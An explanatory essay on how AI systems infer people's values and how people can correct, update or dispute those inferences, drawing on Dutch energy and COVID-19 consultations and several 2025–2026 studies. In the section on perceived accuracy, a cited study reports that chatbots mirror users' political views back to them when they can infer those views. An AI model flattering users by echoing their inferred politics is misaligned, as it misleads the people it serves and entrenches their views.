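# How people can revise the values that AI infers about them, and stay in control of the inference

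## What AI value inference produces and why it needs revising

Value inference means working out which values matter in a situation and how each person ranks them, based on what people do and the reasons they give. AI researchers study it because a system that acts on people's behalf, or tells a government what its citizens want, needs some account of what those people care about. It is part of value alignment, the wider effort to make AI systems behave in accordance with human values. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers on alignment and found their definitions of it diverse and often shallow. It describes alignment as an ongoing process between humans and machines that must cope with values that differ between groups and contexts. On that view, a system cannot infer someone's values once and keep the result.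 The result will contain mistakes, and the person may change.

### Five terms and one homeowner

A *value* is an abstract motivation, such as freedom or safety, that a person treats as a reason for choosing and acting. Suppose Femke, a homeowner, buys solar panels and writes in a municipal survey that her energy bill had become frightening and that she likes not depending on a supplier. The values of cost-effectiveness and self-determination are easy to infer from her answer.

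A *value list* is the set of named and defined values that a system can recognise in a given context. For Femke's municipality, it might contain cost-effectiveness, self-determination and sustainability. The definitions matter as much as the names, because if "cost-effectiveness" covers only public spending, it excludes Femke's private energy bill.

A *value classifier* is a model that identifies which values on the list a text expresses. For Femke's sentence, a good classifier returns cost-effectiveness and self-determination. A poor one might return sustainability, which she never mentioned, because of the words "solar panels".

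*Value weights* are numbers or a ranking that show how important each value on the list is to a person or group. Femke's might be 60 for cost-effectiveness, 30 for self-determination and 10 for sustainability. Numbers carry more information than a ranking. Weights of 40, 35 and 25 put the three values in the same order, but describe someone who would give up much less self-determination for a cheaper contract.

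A *value system* is a value list together with one person's or one group's weights or ranking over it. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) defines it formally as a pair ⟨V, R⟩, where V is a non-empty set of values and R is a reflexive, transitive and total ranking of them. "Total" means that for any two values, the person ranks one at least as high as the other, with ties allowed. Femke's value system is her municipality's list plus the order cost-effectiveness ≻ self-determination ≻ sustainability. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that people may find two values incomparable, but they keep the total order as a first step because nobody has an easy way to aggregate partial orders fairly.

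### From behaviour to a group's values in three steps

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) provides the framework that organises most of this work, dividing value inference into identification, estimation and aggregation. The inference uses behavioural data, which in this framework means both people's actions and the justifications they give for them.

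Identification takes such data from a particular decision context and produces a list of values for the next step. Psychologists and ethicists have long published lists of basic human values, but these are too general for tasks such as designing an energy policy, and experts wrote them without involving the people concerned. Context also changes what a value means and how much it matters. For example, someone who generally puts freedom above safety may do the opposite during a pandemic. The framework therefore calls for a representative group of stakeholders to help build the list, for instance by using software to work through a collection of opinions, and for the list to be updated over time.

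Estimation uses the list of values and one person's choices and reasons to produce that person's value system. This step includes labelling the reasons with values. Liscio's dissertation, *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* (2024), makes labelling a separate step and ends the process at the individual, leaving out aggregation. The separation is useful for revision because a misread sentence needs a different correction from a wrong ranking of values.

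Aggregation combines individual value systems into one or several value systems for the group. The result depends on an ethical choice. A utilitarian rule selects the consensus closest to the majority, while an egalitarian rule minimises the distance between the consensus and the person furthest from it. When people fall into distinct clusters, a single consensus may represent no actual person, so the framework recommends several.

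### Why behaviour alone is not enough

The simplest way to learn people's values would be to ask. Questionnaires that do so tend to yield incomplete and hypothetical answers, which match real conduct poorly, so Liscio and colleagues prefer to start from what people do. But actions underdetermine values even in the plainest case:

> Femke buys solar panels.
> She may care about sustainability, about money, about both, or about neither.

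In the last case, perhaps the whole street was doing it and she did not want to be the exception.

Watching her for longer would not settle the matter. Mindermann and Armstrong proved a general version of this in 2018, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a hidden reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a hidden planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π, which is what the person does in every situation, and has to find a pair for which p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is that one possible planner produces π whatever the reward function is.

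So Femke's behavior would look the same whether she wants solar panels and acts sensibly, hates them and reliably does the opposite of what would serve her, or wants nothing and merely acts. More data of the same sort cannot help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly. A system that acts on a reward function chosen this way may serve the person badly, since the observations cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

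Scientists usually break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair, and found the absurd pairs among the simplest. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity cannot separate what a person wants from its exact opposite. The simplicity argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, and only informal reasoning supports the claim that a humanly plausible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. The basic theorem doesn't depend on that choice of language or that claim. Breaking the tie requires a normative assumption, a prior commitment about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, which observation cannot supply.

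In value inference, that commitment comes from the reasons people state. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues consider people's written motivations as well as their choices, partly in answer to Mindermann and Armstrong. They justify this with the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's claim that "valuing is deliberatively consequential". On this account, valuing privacy partly means treating effects on privacy as reasons when deciding what to do. If Femke deliberated before she bought the panels, the values that moved her should appear in her explanation.

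This assumption is sensible, but it can fail. Writing a motivation is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too unless we assume that people mostly mean what they write. Some people write what sounds respectable. Others choose by gut feeling and find reasons afterwards, a possibility the paper excludes by considering only valuing as deliberation. People's judgements of their own values can also be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), the preprint of the 2018 paper, cites evidence that these judgements shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Femke's correction of an inferred ranking is better evidence than an outsider's guess, but she may later correct it again.

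### The energy survey in Súdwest-Fryslân

Much of the evidence on revising inferred values comes from one Dutch consultation. Its method, Participatory Value Evaluation, puts citizens in the position of a policy maker. *Including young people, cutting time and producing useful outcomes* (Mouter, Shortall and colleagues, 2021) describes how participants see online the options the government is considering, their effects and the constraints that apply. They then recommend a choice and explain it in writing, usually within half an hour. Economists first designed the method as an alternative to cost-benefit analysis, with participants choosing public projects within a fixed budget. The method is useful for value inference because every participant can leave both a choice and a reason for it.

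Súdwest-Fryslân, a large municipality in the north of the Netherlands, had seen several conflicts over wind farms and wanted to know what its residents found important in future energy policy. In March 2020, as Itten and Mouter (2022), in *When Digital Mass Participation Meets Citizen Deliberation*, recount, 45 residents drafted six options with the help of experts and moderators. The one on storage was an idea that the municipality had not considered. The online consultation ran from 10 April to 17 May 2020, and participants divided 100 points among the options. The official results, which Spruit and Mouter (2020), in *1376 inwoners van Súdwest-Fryslân over het toekomstige energiebeleid van hun gemeente*, reported that June, were these:

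| Option | Average points | Participants who gave it 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 31.59 | 160 |
| Residents do it themselves | 23.36 | 275 |
| The market decides | 9.93 | 611 |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 16.17 | 380 |
| Focus on storage | 13.89 | 402 |
| Become the energy supplier of the Netherlands | 5.05 | 800 |

The report counts 1,376 participants (Itten and Mouter give 1,356), of whom 876 wrote a total of 3,229 motivations. Four annotators manually marked the words that pointed to values and agreed on a list of 18 values. For their experiments on automatic estimation, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues later kept only the five values with at least 250 mentions: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

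A forum of 12 residents turned the consultation's results into advice, which the municipal council adopted unanimously in September 2020. No AI took part in that decision. The later studies use the archived answers to test what AI could have inferred from them.

### Where error can enter

Who answers can skew the results before any inference. According to Spruit and Mouter, 62% of participants had a higher education, compared with 26% in the province, and 45% generated their own energy, while only 13% of the municipality's households had solar panels. Reweighting corrects part of this, but it assumes that the few participants from an underrepresented group resemble the rest of that group. Only 46 participants were under 25. The format also limits the answers. In an appendix to *When Digital Mass Participation Meets Citizen Deliberation*, one participant remarks that many people would find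 dividing points difficult, and the 500 participants who wrote no motivation left only points to interpret.

The options people are given shape the values they mention. Annotators found leadership in a motivation 458 times, and 349 of those concerned the option under which the municipality takes the lead. Other options might well have led people to mention different values.

Among participants who wrote about their worries, 14% raised fairness, often fearing that Friesland would get the wind turbines and the cities in the west would get the benefits. Spruit and Mouter made fairness one of their six main conclusions. But it was not a dominant theme when people explained the points they gave. Spruit and Mouter take this as a sign that participants saw none of the six options as fairer than the others. If a value matters a great deal to people but does not help them choose between the options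 on offer, a system that learns only from their choices and their reasons for those choices will underrate it.

The five-value list omits fairness entirely. It also omits sustainability, even though the survey was about renewable energy. The researchers shortened the list to keep their experiments manageable, a defensible choice for that purpose. But using it to describe the residents would be a serious error, because no later step can restore a missing value. The classifier has no label for it, so it can't appear in any resident's ranking or in the group's.

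Even with a complete list, the classifier can mislabel a motivation, and the estimated weights can be wrong when a participant's choices conflict with her reasons. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues distinguish two causes of such a conflict, which look the same in the data alone. The system may have made a mistake, such as misclassifying a text. The conflict may also be genuine, because the participant has different ideas about which values an option serves or does not act on the values she professes.

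Combining individual value systems into one for the group also requires choosing an aggregation rule, and a person may accept the value system inferred for her but reject the group's. Liscio and colleagues imagine a citizen called Amber, whose inferred values differ noticeably from the group's in a consultation on COVID-19 rules. The list of values may leave out something she cares about, the system may have misinterpreted her behavior, or she may dispute that she differs from the others at all. Someone has to find out which of these is the case, and Liscio and colleagues hold that any adjustment should not be fully automatic.

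Adjustments also differ in how many people they affect. If Femke moves sustainability up in her own ranking, she changes her own value system and, slightly, the group's. If she persuades the municipality to redefine cost-effectiveness, or if her corrections retrain the classifier, the results can change for people who didn't ask for the change. This raises the question of whether the person concerned, everyone affected, the researchers or the municipality may revise the list, the classifier, the weights and the aggregation rule. It also raises the question of who controls the revisions by deciding which corrections count and how far they extend to other people.

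## Correcting an error, changing one's mind and disagreeing with the group

A person who objects to the values that a system has inferred for her may be making a *correction* because the system got her wrong. Anyone who relied on the old entry should then reconsider, since it was never true. She may instead have had a *change of mind* since the system described her accurately, in which case she needs a new entry, but the old one remains true of its date. Or she may accept the description of herself but object to how someone compared or combined it with other people's. This is *dissent*, and it calls the group's result into question without changing her entry.

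A system that mistakes a change of mind for a correction will make worse inferences about other people. Suppose a woman writes in April that closing the parks is an attack on her freedom. In May, after talking to a nurse, she puts safety first and deletes freedom from her profile. If the system treats the deletion as a correction and retrains its classifier on it, the classifier wrongly learns that her April sentence had nothing to do with freedom. It will then misread similar sentences from other people.

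### Amber's possible complaints

Liscio and colleagues imagine a COVID-19 consultation in which participants discuss the proposed rules online and vote on them, and the system infers values from these discussions and votes. The values it infers for one participant, Amber, differ from the group's, and her software agent tries to find out why. It can look for the cause in the value list, the estimate of her value system or the aggregation.

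Suppose Amber's main worry is her mother, alone in a care home, and the system's list of values contains freedom, safety and prosperity but nothing about family ties. The system classifies her comments on visiting rules as being about freedom. She can't fix this by changing the weights on her values, because giving freedom less weight would make it look as if she doesn't mind a ban on visits. Fixing it requires reopening the list, which affects every participant.

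Even if the list is adequate, the system may have misread her. Perhaps she upvoted a proposal to keep schools open because she was thinking of children who are not safe at home, but the system counted it as a vote for freedom. The system can ask why she upvoted it, or show her which values it found in her comments. Often only her profile needs correcting. But Liscio and colleagues also mention a language model that needs to account for a minority language, where other people who write in that language probably have the same error in their profiles, whether or not they complain.

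Their third diagnosis is that Amber disputes that her values differ from society's at all. The distance between two sets of weights is arithmetic, but the group's value system depends on the rule used to combine its members' values. Suppose ten people divide 100 points between safety and freedom, and nine give safety 80 while Amber gives it 20. The utilitarian rule, which follows the majority, puts the group at 80, 60 points from Amber. The egalitarian rule puts it at 50, 30 points from everyone. Amber's values are the same in both cases, so she can reasonably attribute the gap to the rule.

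The fix is to reconsider the rule, but she can't decide that alone. One reason is that, as Liscio and colleagues warn, a single misreport can significantly affect an egalitarian result. If Amber claimed to give safety 0, the egalitarian result would drop to 40, while the utilitarian one would stay at 80.

None of the diagnoses on this list covers a change of mind, where nothing was wrong to begin with. To tell a change of mind from a correction, the agent can ask whether the April comments expressed what she thought in April. People misremember their earlier views, so it also helps to keep dated versions of a profile instead of overwriting it.

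The investigation may also find no fault. Liscio and colleagues accept that Amber's values may still differ from the group's after all the checking. She is then in a minority and needs a way to express her disagreement.

A person may even reject an inference because it is accurate. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) found only a weak correlation (0.263) between how accurate people judged an AI's inferences about them to be and how comfortable they were with those inferences. People who disliked an accurate inference often objected that the information was sensitive or private. Existing controls don't address this complaint well. Chatbots let users read and delete stored memories, but an inference goes beyond anything the user stated, as *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out. If Amber deletes a true inference, the system should respect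 the deletion without treating it as evidence that the inference was false.

### Is a person the final authority on her own values?

All of this relies on asking Amber. Philosophers use the term *first-person authority* for the presumption that a person's sincere statements about their own mind are correct, and that other people need a special reason to doubt them. There are good reasons to accept this presumption when the statements are about values.

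A person knows things that the data leave out, such as the reasons she considered and dropped, and what she would do in situations that have not come up yet. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers a professor's email while she is away. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The professor has refused extensions in milder cases because she values consistency, so the assistant refuses this one in her name. She would have granted it, because in a case this severe she puts care for the student above consistency.

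Another kind of support comes from Scheffler, who holds that valuing something means treating it as a reason. Some philosophers have instead treated valuing as a form of desiring, but a person can value someone's leadership skills without wanting them for herself, as Liscio and colleagues note in their study of the energy survey. If Scheffler is right, the person who deliberated seems best placed to report what she treated as a reason.

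There is also a political argument. In the same study, Liscio and colleagues treat valuing as deliberation to support and legitimise participation. If software overrides a citizen's own account of what she cares about, she has reason to doubt that the consultation took her views into account.

The case against relying on professed values is that people often don't act on them. Plenty of people profess sustainability and fly four times a year. The usual reply is that this is weakness of will, which presupposes that the person really holds the value she fails to act on. That seems right for occasional lapses but becomes less convincing as they pile up, and a municipality learns little about what a person will put up with from a value she never gives anything up for. When a person's choices and motivations conflict and the system has not made a mistake, Liscio and colleagues propose to help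 her reflect and let her change her choice or add reasons. Leaving the resolution to her is reasonable as long as she has really looked at the conflict.

A more troubling objection is that people may construct their preferences at the moment someone asks. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers, picked the better one in each pair and explained their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their pick. They noticed 9% of these swaps. Some praised the rejected answer for qualities that their actual choice lacked.

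Judging a stranger's chatbot answers is very different from knowing one's own values, and people do better when more is at stake. In the older experiments that Wu summarises, researchers secretly reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, and people immediately noticed between a third and half of the reversals, which is still worryingly few. Some people defended the reversed position, and reversed political attitudes even shifted voting intentions.

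These results suggest that accepting an inferred value profile is weaker evidence about its accuracy than rejecting it. Someone who clicks "yes, that's me" may not have noticed that the profile is wrong, whereas someone who objects must have noticed something. So a high acceptance rate shouldn't be very reassuring, and a system that only asks people to confirm its inferences will get too few corrections.

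Defenders of first-person authority can reply that people keep this authority even if they partly construct their values while deliberating. Stating a value is then more like making a decision than reading an instrument, and nobody else is entitled to make that decision for them. This is a good reply, but it applies only to decisions people make under decent conditions, with enough time and the evidence available to them.

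People also describe themselves as they would like to be. Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, which studied communication style rather than values. They had a language model rate 20 colleagues on a standard inventory using their workplace messages, then let each person compare the ratings with their own and read the quotations behind them. Some reviews exposed the model's mistakes, while others led people to revise their own ratings. People were also deciding which version of themselves they wanted an agent to represent. The aspirational version may suit an agent that writes someone's emails, but it distorts a consultation meant to describe what residents care about.

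The debate conflates the factual question of what a person values with the question of what a system may say or do in her name. She is usually the best single witness to her own values, though she can be wrong about them. Even when she is wrong, her word should normally settle what the system may say or do in her name, just as a vote counts even if the voter misjudged her own interests. Neither kind of authority extends to determining the group's values, since other people have a stake in them.

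### A value that someone denies and all her choices display

Suppose Noor, who takes part in the same consultation as Amber, votes against every restriction and upvotes every argument for lifting one. Her agent ranks freedom as her top value. She tells it that freedom is not one of her values.

Noor may be right because something else explains her votes. If she owns a café, every vote also fits a concern for her livelihood, and more votes of the same kind can't separate the two explanations. Asking her whether she would still oppose closing the cafés if the state replaced her income can. If she wouldn't, her denial was an ordinary correction.

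Or suppose Noor has no café. She hates being told what to do, but she considers this childish and gives it no weight when she thinks a question through. Even so, it decides how she votes. On Scheffler's account, her denial is then true, because freedom motivates her without counting as a reason for her. A model that predicted her votes from a love of freedom would be right nearly every time but would still misdescribe her values.

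Noor's denial is hardest to accept when her own written reasons contradict it. Her comments object to the curfew as an intrusion, even on nights when she had no plans to go out, which means she was treating freedom as a reason. On Scheffler's view, those comments are evidence against her denial, so the view supports first-person authority less than it first seemed to. It gives a person's reasons more weight than her bare choices, but it does not give her summary of those reasons more weight than the reasons themselves, which other people can read in her comments.

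Even then, the agent should show Noor her comments and ask whether she values freedom. She may dislike the word "freedom" because a party she despises uses it as a slogan, in which case the value needs a better name or definition in the list. If she reads her comments and still says no, the agent should leave freedom out of the value system it uses on her behalf and keep the conflicting evidence separate. Noor's answer alone hardly affects the group result, but if several hundred residents disown the same value, a result based only on their statements will describe the town badly. The municipality should therefore publish the stated and inferred results side by side.

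### Twenty people and a chatbot named Day

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) showed 20 people an AI's account of their values. The participants, recruited through personal and professional networks, had an average age of 23 and 15 cultural identities among them. For about a month, each person chatted with Day, a chatbot running on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed Day to act as a curious friend, and their instructions did not mention values. The average participant sent 159 messages over eight or nine sessions.

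Participants also completed a standard survey, the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each of its 57 items describes something that might be important to a person, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much it is like them. Three items measure each of 19 values. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then answered the same items as if it were the participant, using only the chats, and gave a reason for every answer. The participants examined the results in long interviews.

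On average, the model matched the participant's own answer exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Two people answering at random on a six-point scale would land within one point of each other 44% of the time, so the second figure is less impressive than it sounds. For the value of thinking for oneself ("self-direction thought" in the survey), the model came within one point on 74.6% of items, but its weighted kappa was 0.01. Weighted kappa measures agreement after subtracting what chance would produce, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A model can get close on such a value by giving everyone a high score, without learning anything about the individual. The best kappa was 0.48, for humility.

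The model consistently overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition and power. Yun and colleagues think it probably inherited this bias from its training data. In a consultation, such a bias would make traditionally minded residents look more like everyone else. They could correct their own profiles, but the bias would remain in the profiles of those who didn't check.

The model also treated silence about a value as evidence that it mattered little to the person. One man rated his country's security 5 out of 6 in the survey, but the model gave it 2 because he never talked about it. Another man rated wealth 5 and the model gave it 2, citing among other things a cheap kebab he had eaten for lunch. Similarly, when the system built by Shang and colleagues finds no evidence of a behaviour, it assigns a default score that reflects the behaviour's absence. Leaving the score blank would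 be more accurate and would prompt the person to supply what is missing.

Some mistakes came from confusing similar values. A woman had told Day "I literally exist as if I'm embarrassed to exist", and the model gave her 6 out of 6 for wanting never to be shamed. She had given herself 3, explaining that she doesn't care much what others think of her. Her explanation was a good one, because the model had mistaken her private shame for concern about her public image. Her case is a real, milder version of Noor's.

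In the blind comparison, each participant saw two unlabelled charts, one from her own survey answers and one from the model's, and picked the one that represented her values better. Fifteen picked the chart from their own answers and five picked the AI's. Those five choices don't show that the AI knew the participants better than they knew themselves, because two of the five were correcting survey answers that had recorded their values poorly. One had misread some of the questions, which the model had read correctly. The other said that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale and that she might answer more decisively a second time.

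The man who had rated national security 5 accepted the model's score of 2 after reading its reason, saying: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, but the only evidence the model had offered him was his silence on the subject. Yun and colleagues classify his response as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, a follow-up essay by Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026), reports that several participants noticed this bias in themselves as it was happening. A log that recorded only "user accepted the AI's score" would not distinguish him from the woman who had misread the questions, even though only she could point to a reason for the change, the wording that had misled her.

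Yun and colleagues recommend adding friction to such explanations by showing reasons against the inference next to the reasons for it, displaying uncertainty, and linking to the chat passages. It also helps to collect the person's own answers first, as they did, so that the revised view can be compared with those answers.

### What perceived accuracy shows

After the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, though some may have agreed beforehand. Only seven agreed that AI can *have* human values. Someone can believe that AI is able to understand human values and still reject its portrait of their own, which is how most participants could agree with the first statement yet prefer their own chart.

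People can also recognise themselves in AI output that isn't based on any knowledge of them. In another part of the study, participants rated AI answers to questions about wealth, community and personal matters by how much each answer was "like me", on a scale from 0 to 100. Answers based on their chats scored 77, those based on their survey results scored 73, and those based on random values scored 51. Several people found the random answers agreeable and general enough to fit almost anyone, which suggests that much of the 77 would have been there without any knowledge of the person. But participants were not accepting whatever they saw, since the gap between 77 and 51 is large and answers designed to express the opposite of their views scored only 35.

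An inference about a person's values can be correct even when no evidence supports it. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) therefore scores each claim that a model makes about a user both for whether it is true and for where it came from. The second score records whether the available facts support the claim or whether the model reasonably inferred it, drew it from a stereotype or fabricated it. A model that assumes every young person values independence will often be right, but it will be wrong about those whose values are unusual.

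Hegemann and colleagues have since built a validated questionnaire for perceived value alignment, which they say the field lacked. Yun and colleagues had offered a way to probe people's reactions, but not a tested scale. The 13 items separately measure whether the system seems to understand what matters to the user and whether its actions and results reflect it. This is useful because a person can feel understood by an assistant that then sends the wrong email. But both scores correlate with trust in the system, at about 0.6, and the participants rated scenarios they had watched or read, not portraits of their own values. The scale is designed to measure perception, so a persuasive explanation could plausibly raise the score without making the inference more accurate.

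The models in the Yun study date from mid-2025, and newer ones may well match people's survey answers more closely, which would reduce the number of corrections needed. But people's agreement with the AI would be no easier to interpret, because a more capable model can also write more convincing reasons. One way to tell a real change of mind from deference would be to ask people again some weeks later, without showing them the AI's reasons, and see whether they still describe themselves in the new way.

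Even that test assumes that the person has not spent those weeks talking to a system that reflects her views back to her. Zewe, in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, describes a study in which 38 people used a chatbot for two weeks and then judged that several models had inferred their politics correctly about half the time. The models mirrored users' political views more only when they could infer those views accurately, so the people whose views a system infers best are also the most likely to have them repeated back.

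## Adding, merging and removing values on the list

Participants in the study by Yun and colleagues could dispute any score the model gave them, but the model scored only the 19 values in the survey. Someone who cared most about keeping a minority language alive would have had no bar on the chart to correct. No later step could have added that value, just as none could restore fairness to the shortened energy list.

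*Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) estimates residents' values from the Frisian energy survey, starting from a table with one row for each value and one column for each policy option. A 1 in a cell means that the value is relevant to the option. A value without a row gets no estimate, whatever residents write about it. Evidence for it may also be counted toward the wrong value, as when Amber's worry about visiting her mother counted as a concern for freedom.

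### General lists and lists for one context

The best-known general list, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, has ten basic values, such as security, tradition and self-direction, or 19 in the refined version. Yun and colleagues chose it because people's general values stay fairly stable through life and it comes with a robust questionnaire. It also lets researchers compare a Frisian homeowner with a Korean student. But a council that learns its residents value security more than self-direction still doesn't know whether they would accept turbines next to a village. It would learn more from how much they value landscape preservation and energy independence.

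*Context-specific values* apply within one context and are defined for it. On social media, for example, privacy might mean control over who collects and shares your information, while physical health probably doesn't belong on the list.

Some recent evidence suggests that general lists miss part of what people express. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared the morals that people and a language model drew from stories, and had models tag each moral with Schwartz's ten values. With GPT-4o as the tagger, 35.9% of the human morals and 2.6% of the model's expressed none of the ten. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%. The results differ too much between taggers to measure how much of human morality the list leaves out, but with both taggers the human morals fell outside it far more often than the model's. A team that tests its list on text written by a model will probably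 overestimate how complete the list is.

In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, who filled in a Schwartz questionnaire and later ranked the values that mattered to them in concrete situations. The questionnaire answers correctly predicted which of two values a participant would rank higher in a situation about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rankings also varied by topic, with conformity above self-direction in questions about law and social justice but far below it in questions about personal life choices.

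This is good evidence against applying a person's general weights in a new context. It is weaker evidence against the general list, since the researchers still sorted the situated values under Schwartz's ten headings. They used a language model for the sorting, and its mistakes would also have lowered the 53%.

### How Axies builds a list

*Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that lets a small group of people build a context-specific list of values from a large collection of opinions. Each value on the finished list has a name, some keywords and a *defining goal*, which states what someone who holds the value is trying to achieve.

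A language model called Sentence-BERT first turns every opinion into a vector of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A value v gets a vector too, from its name n and its keywords k:

M(v) = (M(n) + Σ M(k)) / ‖M(n) + Σ M(k)‖

The formula adds the vectors of the name and the keywords, then scales the sum to length 1. The software can then measure the distance between any opinion and any value.

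In the *exploration* phase, each annotator works alone. Nobody can read 60,000 opinions, so the software picks which ones to show by farthest-first traversal. It measures how far each unread opinion is from the nearest opinion that anyone in the group has seen or value that this annotator has added, then shows her the opinion with the greatest distance. If the remaining opinions are one about the view at a distance of 0.15, one about cost at 0.40, and one asking whether tenants can join an energy cooperative at 0.75, she sees the one about tenants. If she then adds a value called "equal opportunities", the distances for similar opinions shrink and those opinions drop down the queue.

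This brings up unusual concerns early, which is useful when compiling a list of values. It may work less well when people express different values in similar words. Of two residents who complain about turbines on the horizon, one might care about the landscape while the other resents the cities that use the power. An annotator who has seen one complaint may never see the other.

The annotator stops when several new opinions in a row have not changed her list. A chart of her progress helps her judge this, but she decides when to stop. If she has formulated a value badly, she can also call up opinions close to it and use them to improve it.

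*Consolidation* is a group task. The annotators pool their lists, and the software shows them the two most similar values. Whoever added each value explains it, if necessary with the opinions that prompted it. The group then has three choices:

- merge the values if they are the same concept, under either name or a new one
- update a name or some keywords if the values differ but the difference is unclear
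- leave both alone, in which case the pair does not come up again

The annotators decide when to stop here too. Finally, they check each value against five of the six features that Schwartz ascribes to values, skipping the one about transcending contexts, and write the defining goals.

None of the three choices splits or deletes a value. That makes sense for a first list, which starts with too many overlapping entries, but revising an old list requires both splitting and deleting.

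### What the experiments found

Four graduate students and two postdocs who researched values formed two groups of three. Each group made one list of values from a Dutch consultation on relaxing COVID-19 measures and another from the Súdwest-Fryslân energy survey.

| | COVID-19 measures | Energy policy |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions in the collection | 59,461 | 3,221 |
| Average exploration time | 69 minutes | 68 minutes |
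| Average number of values per annotator | 11.2 | 12.8 |
| Consolidation time, groups 1 and 2 | 105 and 115 minutes | 110 and 120 minutes |
| Values on the final list, groups 1 and 2 | 11 and 9 | 14 and 13 |
| Average clarity of the values (1 to 5) | 4.41 | 4.11 |

Making a list takes a group about three hours. Two policy experts rated from 1 to 5 how much it would help a policy maker to know citizens' preferences about each value. They did not know which list a value came from. The COVID-19 values scored much higher for COVID-19 decisions than for energy decisions, and the reverse was true of the energy values. A later comparison included Schwartz's ten values, and in each context the list made for it scored higher than Schwartz's. There were only two experts, both graduate students with a background in technology and policy, but the differences were large.

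The researchers also enlarged the crowd of lay evaluators from 52 to 72 for that later comparison. These workers found Schwartz's values clearer than the energy values, as expected of a list refined over decades. The least clear energy value was "distrust", whose defining goal was that big players such as governments should not solve problems on citizens' behalf. But the workers used the context-specific values more often when they labelled 100 opinions from each consultation, and agreed more about where those values applied. Agreement on Schwartz's values was poor on average, and only two of the ten reached the level conventionally called fair. Many of the context-specific values reached or exceeded that level, although agreement was low across all the lists. People seem to find Schwartz's values easier to understand in the abstract but harder to recognise in opinions about a specific topic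 such as wind energy.

The labelling task could not reveal a value that was missing from the list. Workers could only choose values from the list or mark an opinion as containing no value.

The overlap between the two groups' lists is encouraging but easy to overstate, because Liscio and colleagues counted any overlap above zero. They compared two values by dividing the number of opinions with both labels by the number with at least one. By this measure, every value on one list overlapped with at least one value on the other. Some matches were obvious, such as economic prosperity and economic security. "Planning for rainy days" in one energy list corresponded to "technical reliability" in the other. One group's "fairness" covered two of the other group's values, equal opportunities and regional benefits. The four annotators whose labels Siebert and colleagues used had found 18 values in the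 same survey, and their list differed from both groups' lists.

This matters because the residents did not choose between the lists. Liscio and colleagues criticised Axies on this point in 2023, when they set out the wider value-inference framework. They said that stakeholders take part "only passively", through the texts they wrote, while a few experts identify the values. The experts here were highly educated and aged between 20 and 35, and they worked from machine translations into English because not all of them were fluent in Dutch. The residents whose texts led to the label "distrust" might well have called it "independence". It is also unclear how much the AI contributes, because the researchers did not compare Axies with the same procedure without the software.

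### Lists made by language models

Axies samples opinions because people read slowly, a limit that language models have removed. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) started from 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude models during one week in February 2025, and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then identified the values in each conversation, finding 3,307 distinct values in the AI's answers and 2,483 in the users' messages.

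Nobody can rank 2,483 values, because they form about 3.1 million pairs, compared with 91 for the 14 values on the longest Axies list. For the AI values, the researchers automatically grouped similar ones into 266 clusters, then 26, then five, and edited the names by hand. The resulting hierarchy has a short list at the top and still separates "patient autonomy" from "team autonomy" at the bottom. A municipality could split a value in such a hierarchy by going down one level.

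Human reviewers found that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time. This mostly shows that the model rarely invented values, and is weaker evidence about what it left out. Huang and colleagues also excluded many values on purpose. To protect users' privacy, they recorded human values only when someone had stated them explicitly, so they found none in 54.9% of the conversations. They also discarded any value that appeared in only one or a few conversations. These precautions are sensible, but they would keep a value held by a single resident off a municipality's list.

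The list also reflects what people use chatbots for. The most common human values were authenticity, efficiency and clarity, which sound like what people want when they ask for help with writing. More capable models would extract values from the same conversations more accurately, but those values would be no more relevant to energy policy.

Other studies use a narrower idea of motivation when extracting values. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) used GPT-4o to name, in one to four words, the core value behind each option in dilemmas from Reddit. Two annotators checked 800 of its answers, and an answer passed only if both accepted it. But the method assumes that one dominant value motivates each option. Femke bought her solar panels to save money and to depend less on a supplier, and this method would lose one of those reasons.

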